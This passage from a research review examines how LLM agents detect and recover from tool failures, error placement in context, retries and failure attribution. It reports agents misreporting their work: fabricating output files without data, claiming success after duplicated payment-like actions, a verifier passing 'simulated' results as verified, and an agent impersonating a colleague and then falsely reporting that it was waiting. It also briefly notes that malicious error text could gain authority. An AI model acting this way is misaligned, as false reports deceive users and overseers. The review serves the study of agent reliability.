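| Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools may fail; check fields, values and types | Success with temporary silent faults: 6.8% → 43.3% |
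| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same | Success with temporary silent faults: 5.8% → 27.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | The same | Success with temporary silent faults: 9.5% → 9.3% |

ToolMaze's instruction worked much better than Kraishan's for some models, possibly because it tells the agent what to look for and what to do if a step can't be completed. Another possible reason is that many of ToolMaze's silent faults are blatant, such as missing fields, irrelevant responses and physically impossible values, so an agent can catch them by inspecting the result alone. Kraishan's corrupted numbers are typically 20 to 60% too high or too low, and an agent can often detect that only by checking other information in the context.

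Telling models to doubt their tools can make them less accurate when the tools are right. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with their own knowledge, the share of wrong values they adopted fell to 67.6%, but their accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling models to verify with more tool calls did not change accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues added a separate step in which the agent had to judge whether a result was trustworthy before using it. All three models they tested noticed more wrong values and queried the original tool again more often. Task success rose less, and it didn't rise at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

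Some of the benefit of checking may come from making a second attempt. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, controlled for this by running data-analysis tasks twice and keeping the second answer, without mentioning the first or asking for a check. When corruption stopped after the first faulty result, repeating the task alone helped, because the second run could get clean data. When later results could also be corrupted, agents still gave wrong answers after checking, so a check that uses the same broken tool may only repeat the error.

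### From noticing to recovery

Within each type of fault in Kraishan's trials, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent had noticed the fault. After Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, which could be due to chance. Across all faults, agents recovered 55.6% of the time when they had noticed and 55.7% when they hadn't, but this comparison is misleading because corrupted values were the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from.

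What an agent does after noticing seems to matter more. In RITE, agents that noticed a wrong value succeeded 66% of the time if they queried its source again and 39% if they didn't. The agents chose whether to query again, so part of the difference may be because they did so in easier cases. In one run, an agent that queried again recovered the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then applied its own rule about which period counted and chose the wrong answer.

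### Early faults in short runs

Kraishan's study can't show whether agents notice fewer faults as the context grows, because no run had more than 15 tool calls and the faults occurred early, at a median of step 3, with 42% at step 1 or 2. Timeouts and corrupted values both occurred at a median of step 2, so timing doesn't explain the difference in how often agents noticed them. But these rates may not hold for an agent on its fiftieth call, with 80,000 tokens of history.

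Results from RITE hint that agents notice wrong values less often later in a workflow. They noticed 26% of early ones, 18% of those in the middle and 12% of late ones. The history always ended at the wrong value, so late values came with a longer history and at a later stage of the task, and these results can't separate the two effects. Only 13 of the 167 values were late, and the mix of error types may also have differed by position. Task success rose from 31% for early values to 40% for late ones, possibly because a late error has fewer remaining steps to affect.

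## How the error is placed in the conversation when the agent must act

An agent that notices an error must still choose whether to retry, change the call or stop, and that choice can depend on how the harness presents the error. Woo and colleagues studied this in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, keeping the error text the same and changing the conversation around it.

### One failed call in five forms

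The controlled tests used three of the error kinds described earlier: transient (retry), fixable (correct the call) and unrecoverable (stop and tell the user). For each kind, the researchers wrote a sentence telling the model what to do. They also wrote a note restating the failed call and its error.

Suppose a user asks about a flight and the agent's call to a flight-status tool fails with "HTTP 503 Service Unavailable", a transient error. The five forms present it like this:

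| Form | User's request | Failed call and result | New user message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C0, unchanged | Is KE902 on time? | flight_status(flight=KE902): HTTP 503 Service Unavailable | none |
| C1, guidance in the tool message | Is KE902 on time? | flight_status(flight=KE902): HTTP 503 Service Unavailable. This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed. | none |
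| C2, note replaces the failed call | Is KE902 on time? Note from the tool runtime: the last attempt called flight_status with flight=KE902 and it failed with: HTTP 503 Service Unavailable. This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed. | removed | none |
| C3, note after the failed call | Is KE902 on time? | flight_status(flight=KE902): HTTP 503 Service Unavailable | the same note and guidance as in C2 |
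| C4, note in a new message, failed call removed | Is KE902 on time? | removed | the same note and guidance as in C2 |

In every form except C0, the guidance includes the correct action, so the scores measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it could have worked out the right action alone.

### Restating the error

Study 1 used 60 invented scenarios with six read-only tools, such as parcel tracking and room booking records. It compared C0, C1, C2 and a version of C2 without guidance. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a difference between two forms could come only from the text. After a transient error, six models repeated the call this often:

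| Model | C0 | C1 | Note without guidance | C2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the error was left in the tool message, five of the six models retried in at most 37% of cases. With the note, they almost always retried. They also corrected fixable errors in 98 to 100% of cases with C2, compared with 2 to 80% with C0. Two models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

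The form of delivery mainly changed what the models did about an error they had noticed. The low retry rates don't mean that they missed it. The same five models stopped after every unrecoverable error in C0, so they probably tended to stop after any failure. The researchers later read some of the models' answers to unrecoverable errors, and nearly all of those answers restated the cause.

A note without guidance can make a model call again when it should stop. After unrecoverable errors, the note reduced the rate of correct stopping from 100% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 60% for Qwen3-8B. Adding the guidance sentence brought both rates back to 100%.

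### The model that would not stop

Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite tendency and called again after nearly every error. With C2, it did not stop after any of the 60 unrecoverable errors, and in 55 of those cases it repeated the call until it reached the five-turn limit.

Woo and colleagues tried several other wordings, including "Do not call any tool again." They also presented the text as coming from the user and put the note in a system message. The model still did not stop in any of the 60 cases. When they kept the failed call and its result and added a new user message after them, it stopped in 59.

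Neither a single failed call nor a new message was enough alone to make the model stop reliably. With the failed call kept but no new message (C0), it stopped in about 1 of 60 cases. With a new message but no failed call (C4, tested in Study 2), it never stopped. Without a new message, it stopped in 41 cases when the history had two failed calls and in 58 when it had three.

### Keeping the failed call

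Study 2 tested all five forms on 60 new scenarios, with seven models of 3 to 35 billion parameters and six of 27 to 70 billion. C3, which keeps the failed call, led to correct actions more often than C2, by an average of 3.9 points in the smaller models and 5.3 points in the larger ones.

These averages come almost entirely from the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with C0, 2% with C2 and 100% with C3, so removing the failed call broke a behavior that had worked without any intervention. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the average difference between C3 and C2 was close to zero. Some models also did worse with C3. Qwen2.5-7B dropped by 2.8 points, and Llama-3.1-8B retried calls that had failed transiently in 82% of cases instead of 100%.

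The researchers then took 30 points from six real sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent, and inserted each kind of error at each point. One model from each size group chose the next action, which was correct this often:

| Form | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | 21% | 23% |
| C2 | 51% | 46% |
| C3 | 56% | 58% |

Both note forms clearly beat C0. The advantage of C3 over C2 is less certain. For the first model, it could easily be chance (*p* = 0.58). For the second, it was significant (*p* = 0.027), but only when a response with several calls counted as correct if any one call was correct. Under a stricter rule, the advantage shrank to 6.7 points and was no longer significant.

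Scores were much lower than in the invented scenarios. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B acted correctly in at least 98% of Study 1's C2 conversations, but in only 51% of the real histories. Length might explain part of this drop, but a coding session also allows other reasonable actions, such as reading a different file, which the scoring would count as wrong.

### From one step to whole tasks

For Study 3, Woo and colleagues built C3 into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine had to recognize errors from their text and decide which guidance to attach. On ToolMaze, the benchmark with temporary and permanent tool faults, the pass rates were:

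| Fault | 7–8B models, without notes | 7–8B models, with notes | 32–70B models, without notes | 32–70B models, with notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.0% | 60.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Temporary, explicit | 2.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Permanent, explicit | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |

The notes raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones, averaged over temporary and permanent faults. The scoring suits the intervention because it depends on how the model responds to the failure. A run with a temporary fault passes only if the model calls the failed tool at least twice. A run with a permanent fault passes if the model calls no other tool after the failure, so a pass there means that the model stopped, not that it completed the task.

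The engine attached the correct guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and the wrong guidance to 3.9%. The researchers also tested a harness that was given the kind of every injected fault and put the guidance in the tool message, as in C1. This harness outperformed the engine by 16.8 and 18.5 points, even though C1 had been the weaker form in most models. Identifying the kind of error may therefore matter more than where the guidance appears, although the comparison changes both.

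The notes made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, the 24 tasks from Kraishan's study. After explicit errors, agreement with the correct final state went from 80.2% to 79.1% for the smaller models and from 77.4% to 77.9% for the larger ones. The engine gave no guidance about missing tools because it treated that error as ambiguous. The engine also changes only one step, which may not be enough to change how a long task ends.

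In a small test with Qwen Code, a data service refused access. With the notes, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs, after a single request each time. Without them, Qwen3-8B reported it in 67% of runs and wrote a result file in 33%, while Qwen3-32B did each in 50%. The agent must have made up these files because it had no data.

### Why this is not a pure position effect

The forms differ in several ways at once. The table separates the changes as far as the experiments allow:

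| Comparison | What changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0 to C1 | Guidance | More correct retries and corrections in 5 of 6 models |
| C0 to a note without guidance | Message role, restated error, failed call removed | More correct retries and corrections in 5 of 6 models, but less correct stopping in 2 |
| C1 to C3 | Message role, restated error, new message | More correct retries and corrections in 10 of 13 models |
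| C2 to C4 | New message | Almost no difference in the smaller models |
| C4 to C3 | Failed call kept | 3.8 and 1.9 points better on average, and 98 points better for stopping in Llama-3.1-8B |

Only the comparisons of C0 with C1, C2 with C4, and C4 with C3 come close to isolating a single change. Restating the error produces a large gain, but it also introduces a new role, a second description of the call and often a changed history. Similarly, the second copy of a problem in Context Rot Evaluation both repeated the problem and put it in a better position.

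The error also stays close to the end of the context in every form. In the invented scenarios of Study 2, the text the model had not yet processed, which included the error, had a median length of 78 tokens in C0, 94 in C2 and 171 in C3. In the real histories it was about 950 to 1,080 tokens. The study therefore cannot show what happens when an error is in the middle of a long context or tens of thousands of tokens from the end.

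The engine adds a note only for failures since the model's last message, so the note covers only the decision step. At the next request, the note is gone and the history contains the failure in its original form. Woo and colleagues did not test a note that stays in the history or one that restates an older error.

### The same wrong claim in different roles

*The Self-Correction Illusion* tests the effect of message role better, though with reasoning errors rather than failed tools. The researchers asked models to check their work, with or without a copy of the wrong claim (such as 5 × 16 = 96) in a message with another role. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, putting the copy in at least one other role significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the claim. The significant gains ranged from 23 to 93 points.

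The researchers ran a control with Qwen2.5-72B on 30 math problems to separate the effect of the copy's role from that of its later position. The model rejected the claim in 17% of cases when the claim appeared once in the model's reasoning, and in 23% when a copy was added at the end of the reasoning. The rate rose to 70% when the copy appeared at the same late point but in a system message labeled as memory. Repetition and later position therefore explain little of the gain.

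The label's wording matters as well as the role. With a meaningless label in the system message, the rate was 30%, below the 40% for a copy with a neutral wrapper and no separate role. The best role also varied by model. Llama-3.3-70B rejected 60% of wrong math claims presented as a user message but 3% of those presented as a tool result. This is consistent with Woo and colleagues' finding that notes in user messages usually work better than guidance in tool messages.

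Rejecting a claim more often did not lead to significantly more correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer in 77% of cases when only asked to check its work, and in 80% with the memory label. Models often worked out the correct value without mentioning the mistake.

In the experiment described earlier, Ni found that moving a paragraph between the system and user roles had little effect. This doesn't conflict with the other results, because both roles lie outside the model's own reasoning. Ni also found that attributing a wrong note to an authority instead of another participant raised errors by 10 to 27 points. The runtime note is also labeled with its source, so the label may contribute to its effect.

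C3 also carries a risk because it copies text from a tool into a user message, where a malicious error message could have more authority. Woo and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim labeled as memory in 3% of cases by default, but in 70% when it was instructed to trust the memory without checking.

### When the record of a failure encourages repetition

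A failed call in the history can lead a model to copy it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The failed calls contained typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a badly formatted date. Gumaan compared how likely each model was to write the same call before and after the failure entered the context:

*G* = log *P*(failed call, given the context before the attempt) − log *P*(failed call, given that context plus the call and its error)

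A positive *G* means that the record makes the model less likely to repeat the failed call. On average, *G* was negative for all six models. When Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, including the correct one, the failed call's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To test the call separately from the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement that the runtime had received the call. The call alone accounted for 83% of the increase in repetition. More detailed error messages made no measurable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

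The position of the failed step accounted for little of the effect. When Gumaan moved the step from the end of the history to before the successful steps, the log-probability of repeating the call fell by 0.88, compared with an average total effect of about 17. This test moved the failure without rewriting it, unlike Woo and colleagues' forms, but the histories were short and the models very small.

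Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks with different records of its failures:

| Record of a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call and error unchanged | 31% | 42% |
| Unchanged, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Short description instead of the call | 16% | 33% |
| Unchanged, with exact repeats blocked during generation | 8% | 42% |
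| Failed attempt deleted | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition. The model always chose its most likely output, so with no record of the failure, it received the same context and made the same call again. However, less repetition did not lead to more success. This tiny model also often wrote prose when it should have made a call.

Larger models usually respond to the record in the intended direction. Woo and colleagues calculated *G* for most of their models. *G* averaged 0.45 per token in the smaller group and 0.52 in the larger one, and was negative for only about 12% of items. After a transient error, however, becoming less likely to repeat the call is the wrong response, which fits the low retry rates in C0.

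Repetition still occurs in some larger models. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash repeated at least one call exactly in 30 to 45% of task instances on two question-answering benchmarks when it planned one step at a time. The repeats often followed a failed call or an empty result. When the model planned further ahead, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%. These figures don't establish that having the earlier call in its context caused the model to repeat it.

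### Keep failed attempts or remove them?

Ji (2025), who helped build the general-purpose agent Manus, argues in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* for keeping failed actions and their errors in the context. Ji reports that this makes agents less likely to repeat them. An unchanged history is also cheaper to process. The article draws on practical experience and reports no experiment on this point. It also warns that models imitate patterns in their history, which is similar to the mechanism Gumaan measured.

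Observations of agent runs offer some support. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors within the same task. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, and from 76.0% when the earlier error was of the same type. They may have reused what had worked before, or errors that recur may be easier to fix. The study didn't compare these runs with ones in which the earlier error was no longer in the history.

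The opposing argument is that a failed attempt contaminates the next one. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an attempt as *T* steps that must all succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ on later attempts, when the context contains a failure. If *p*₀ = (1 − ε₀)^*T* and *p*₁ = (1 − ε₁)^*T*, then:

*P*(success within *K* attempts) = *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)]

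Yang applied this formula to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula gives 81.2% when *p*₁, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure, is 0.113. With eight steps per attempt, the error rate per step is then about seven times as high after a failure.

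This is weak evidence for contamination. Yang chose *p*₁ to match the result, so the close fit does not confirm the model. The recommendation to clear the context also follows from the model's assumption that ε₁ is higher than ε₀. Even without contamination, later attempts could succeed less often because the tasks left after a first attempt tend to be the hard ones. Yang accepts this explanation for two other agents, which started afresh each time and had even larger gaps. One solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent.

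Ni provides more direct evidence that earlier text can block a correction. A one-line note with the right answer fixed 80% of the model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but only 23% when the model's wrong reasoning and answer were placed before the note. The model didn't run any tools in this test, so no error message contradicted its first answer.

*PruneTIR* (2026) describes a compromise for models that use tools while reasoning. The model first gets a limited number of turns to fix a failed call. If it doesn't succeed, the method deletes the failed attempts and samples a new call. Because sampling is random, the new call can differ even when the context is the same, whereas Gumaan's deterministic agent could not produce a different call. After several such deletions, the model has to continue without tools for a while.

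Part of the dispute comes from treating deletion of a failed attempt the same as replacing it with a description of the failure. Gumaan's agent did badly when the harness deleted the attempt and left no trace. For most of Woo and colleagues' models in the invented scenarios, C2, which replaced the attempt with a description, worked about as well as keeping everything. A harness should therefore at least keep a record of what failed and why. Whether it should also keep the original call depends on the model, as the Llama results show.

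### Retrying calls with side effects

Repeating a failed call is safe if the tool only reads data. If the tool sends a payment, a timeout may mean that the payment failed, that it succeeded but the confirmation was lost, or that it is still in progress. An agent that follows guidance to retry could then charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues used only read-only tools in their controlled studies and did not measure duplicates in their benchmark tests.

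*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents cause such duplicates. Leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when they could immediately check whether it had happened. The rate was 56% when the request was still in progress and a check could not yet show the result. It was 74% when the network delivered the request twice, which an agent can't prevent by reading an error more carefully. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported success.

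A harness can check the state of the outside system before it allows a retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested such a wrapper and found that agents using it repeated fewer actions that had already succeeded. But checking too early has the weakness that Li found with requests still in progress.

An idempotency key is more reliable. This is an identifier the agent sends with a request so that the service can recognize and ignore a second copy. In Li's tests, offering a key on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. If a call that changes anything lacks such protection, Woo and colleagues advise against attaching retry guidance to it until the harness has verified what happened to the first attempt.

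## Errors further back in the history

An error that an agent misses at the decision step can end up far back in the context, 61,500 tokens from the end in the earlier 60-call example. The agent can still recover if it returns to the old result, or if a later result contradicts its mistaken belief and it drops that belief. In failed runs, agents rarely do either for the mistake that causes the failure.

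### Evidence that agents passed over

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the runs (88) come from Who&When, a benchmark of failed question-answering runs that *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced. The sample combines 20 pilot runs with as many further batches as the budget allowed, and leaves out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form. It identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure and the step at which the failure showed, then looked for any earlier text that contradicted the mistaken belief or action. It had to name the exact step or line for every event.

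In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the history contained evidence against the mistake before the failure showed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs. In 19, they acknowledged it but carried on, as when a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. One run fits none of these groups.

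In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already in the history when the agent made its mistake, so it could have avoided the mistake by looking back. In the other 36, the evidence came later, and the agent needed to revise a mistaken belief already in the history when new text contradicted it.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or its effects. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same loop returned in another form.

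Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case from a different benchmark, a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two earlier results contained evidence that the message had gone to the wrong person.

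These counts give little information about how far back the evidence was. In the Who&When runs, the mistake came a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure appeared a median of 5.5 steps later. Those figures give the positions of the mistake and the failure, but the study doesn't report how many tokens lay between the evidence and the step at which an agent should have used it. We therefore can't tell from the study whether agents ignored old evidence more often than recent evidence. Contradicting evidence was more common in the long runs than in the short ones (90% against 64%), but a longer run also has more text in which a contradiction can appear.

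The sample also contains only failed runs. It excludes runs in which an agent used the evidence and completed the task, so 7 in 68 understates how often agents correct themselves. The annotator knew that each run had failed, which makes contradictions easier to spot, and no human coded the same runs for comparison. As a partial check, the annotator's choice of the first mistake was within one step of Who&When's human label in 59% of runs, though the two labels are defined slightly differently. In about half of the long runs, a content filter stopped the agents and the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written, so those agents lost any later chance to use the evidence.

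Agents repair many lesser mistakes, even in runs that fail. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. Besides the one decisive error in each run, the annotators marked 331 errors, and the agents later repaired 205 of them (62%). Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 harmless errors, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used, went unrepaired. The figures do not separate errors repaired at the next step from those repaired fifty steps later.

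Qi and colleagues also recorded what the decisive errors contradicted. In 400 failed customer-service runs, 52% of these errors conflicted with the task instructions and 46% with something earlier in the run, such as a tool result. In 86 failed coding runs, the figures were 73% and 24%. So agents often act against the instructions, even though these come near the start of the context, a position that models usually handle well.

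### Recognizing a record from 300 steps ago

Distance is easier to study in an artificial task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small open model Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records, one per message, without extended reasoning. For each record, the model wrote a running count, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied word. If the code had already appeared, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The duplicates came 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after the original record. Even 300 steps spanned at most about 17,000 tokens.

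Serval ran the ledger with 20 different sets of records on each of two machines. On the first machine, the model missed this many duplicates:

| Distance from the original | Missed up to step 200 | Missed after step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or 40 steps | 7 of 120 (6%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| 150 steps | none in the ledger | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| 300 steps | none in the ledger | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The model did not miss duplicates of recent records more often as the ledger grew. Older records were harder to recognize, but the model missed fewer duplicates at 300 steps than at 150, so distance alone can't explain the pattern.

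One possible reason for the lower miss rate at distance 300 is the original record's relative position in the ledger. A duplicate at distance 300 always refers to one of the first 100 records, which are in the first quarter of the ledger when the duplicate appears. After step 200, a duplicate at distance 150 refers to a record between 25% and 63% of the way through. The difference would fit a pattern in which agents use information from the middle of the context less reliably.

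Another possible reason is that the model became more likely to report duplicates, real or not. It wrongly called a new code a duplicate once in 3,860 opportunities up to step 200, and 39 times in 3,740 after that. Such a change would also make it miss fewer real duplicates, and every duplicate at distance 300 came in the last quarter of the ledger. The false alarms may be due to interference, since there are more old codes that each new code could resemble. Serval's design ties distance to position in the ledger and cannot separate their effects from those of context length or the number of stored codes.

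Larger models of the same family did much better. After step 173, all 20 ledgers contained at least one recognition error by the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 6 ledgers for the 14-billion model and 2 for the 32-billion model. All of these models had instructions to look for duplicates, but an agent that receives two different payment numbers 85,000 tokens apart usually has no instruction to compare them.

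### A wrong count that persisted

Serval used the running count to plant an error in the model's own history. At the first suitable step from step 100 onwards, Serval replaced the count in the model's latest answer with the true value plus 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later.

The model had plenty of evidence against the new number, because its previous answers had counted up one by one before the count jumped by 11. The jump was also very recent when the model wrote its next line, so depth can't explain why it didn't correct the count at first. The task encourages continuing from the wrong number, since the easiest way to keep a count is to add one to the last value. Agents often rely in the same way on a total or file path they wrote down earlier.

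When each later message began with a reminder of the last valid count, the model returned to the true value within two steps in all 20 runs. But the experimenter, who knew the right answer, supplied these reminders with every message.

A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before each record, which made the count go wrong in most runs. One correct reminder followed the first wrong count. In 15 runs with such an error, the results were:

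| After one reminder | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Never returned to the true count | 5 |
| Correct again, but for fewer than 5 steps | 1 |
| Correct for at least 5 steps, then wrong again | 4 |
| Correct until the end | 4 |
| Too few steps left to judge | 1 |

With a reminder before every record, the count never went wrong in 20 runs. Neutral text of the same length did not help, and the count went wrong in 19 runs. This result is relevant to runtime notes that appear only at the decision step, which might change the next action without stopping the agent from copying the old value afterwards.

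Reminders can also disrupt other parts of a task. When Serval preceded each record with a list of the codes already seen, the model made about a quarter as many recognition errors on the second machine, but it miscounted in all 20 runs, whereas it had never miscounted without added text.

### Do errors lead to more errors?

An old error can also do harm when no later step relies on it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. They call this self-conditioning.

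Long tasks would often go wrong even if the error rate were constant. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, half of runs contain a mistake by step ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is step 69 for *p* = 0.99 and step 693 for *p* = 0.999. With self-conditioning, *p* falls as mistakes accumulate.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

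With an error-free history, any drop in accuracy by turn 100 must come from the longer context or the later turn. Small models showed such a drop, while models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell in large models too. Telling models to reason step by step or to check their answers did not remove this effect, but removing the earlier turns reduced it.

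Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning models therefore do not always self-condition, but this evidence comes from a single model family from 2025. Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other leading models differently, on a single long turn with no history of mistakes. It is uncertain whether the reasoning models of 2026 are equally resistant, especially in long tasks with tools.

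The Qwen3 models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. They may have been unaffected because they ignored those answers, not because they recognized them as wrong. An agent that ignored old tool errors in this way would not imitate them, but it would also miss the information they contain about the task.

Self-conditioning also doesn't fully explain Serval's results. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier model error of any kind, recognition errors still became more frequent after step 200. On the first machine, the model made 3 recognition errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. The second machine gave similar figures, but this is only weak evidence because there were so few errors.

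Reusing a wrong result is a separate problem from self-conditioning. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that keep an early mistake, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, and build on it as if it were correct. Even an agent immune to self-conditioning can reach a wrong answer by reasoning flawlessly from a wrong account balance. Agents in long runs also tend to patch the latest symptom instead of rechecking the old assumption.

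### Finding the error in a finished run

When a model reviews a failed run to find the error, it often picks the wrong step. This happens even though its input includes the fact that the run failed and the text of everything that followed each step, which the agent did not have when it acted.

Qi and colleagues gave seven models failed runs from several benchmarks and asked each for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Only an exact match with the human label counted. They also tested their own method, TrajDebug, which uses Qwen3-235B. It looks for contradictions step by step, summarizes distant history, drops errors that the agent later repaired, and chooses among those that remain. The table gives accuracy by type of run:

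| Runs | Average steps | Seven models, direct question | TrajDebug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, automatically generated | 9 | 29–47% | 48% |
| GAIA, research questions | 29 | 20–35% | 39% |
| τ²-bench, customer service | 29 | 42–53% | 53% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 52 | 12–28% | 22% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 52 | 14–32% | 26% |
| ALFWorld, household text game | 60 | 9–19% | 26% |
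| SWE-Bench Pro, coding | 120 | 7–17% | 24% |

Accuracy was generally lower on longer runs. When Qi and colleagues grouped all runs by length, TrajDebug's accuracy stayed above 20%, while that of the other methods fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on the longest. Length isn't the only factor, since GAIA and τ²-bench runs have the same average length but very different scores.

Some of the decline may come from missing text. For the direct questions, the researchers shortened long runs by hard truncation, so a model may never have received the faulty step or the evidence against it. When they replaced TrajDebug's summaries with the same truncation, its accuracy on coding runs fell from 24% to 15%.

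Among the 50 annotated runs, the longer ones also had more errors, and the average was 7.62 per run. A model that found every error in an average run and picked one at random would be right about 13% of the time, which is close to the scores on the longest runs. The drop in accuracy could therefore come largely from the number of errors rather than their position.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models could judge each agent step in 1,000 runs. Human experts had labeled each of the 8,509 agent steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning, matched 81.6% of these labels and correctly identified the first harmful step, or its absence, in 65.8% of runs.

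On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, models' agreement with the step labels fell by 4 to 13 percentage points. Their accuracy on the first harmful step fell further, by 11 to 22 points. The difference may be partly due to the scoring rule, which also counts later steps that depend on an error as harmful, so a model can get many labels right without identifying where the error began. The Gemini model's performance was fairly stable on long runs with reasoning turned on but declined substantially with it turned off.

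This comparison has the same weakness as TrajDebug's. Long runs may contain more errors, and a model that reports no errors gets no credit when the run contains one. The runs are also short by the standards of coding agents, averaging 3 to 16 agent steps depending on the dataset and outcome.

### Newer models and single errors

Newer models still often name the wrong step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on part of Who&When (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The models named the right step in 43 to 52% of the short runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25 to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29 by the paper's count. The longer set appears to have 28 runs, so one run changes a score by 3.6 percentage points.

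Claude Sonnet 5 also took part in a test with a single error per run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, used 311 runs of a text game, each with 30 steps and one deliberately inserted error. In one, the agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step reported that the book wasn't there. Sonnet 5's scores on the three kinds of run were:

| Runs | Steps | Errors | Right step named |
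| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, short | 9 on average | occurred naturally | 43% |
| Who&When, longer | 29 on average | occurred naturally | 29% |
| Text game | 30 | one inserted | 57% |

Sonnet 5 did better on 30-step runs with one error than on 9-step runs with natural errors. This fits the idea that the number of errors matters more than the length of the run, although the tasks also differ.

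Inserted errors may also be easier to recognize because of their wording. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without access to the rest of the run, and it found the error in all 311 runs. The inserted steps evidently differ in wording from ordinary ones, so a model could find them without comparing them with earlier text. The language models probably did not rely much on wording, because paraphrasing the faulty step hardly changed the accuracy of the two models tested this way. Still, a high score on these runs does not prove that a model checked a step against distant evidence.

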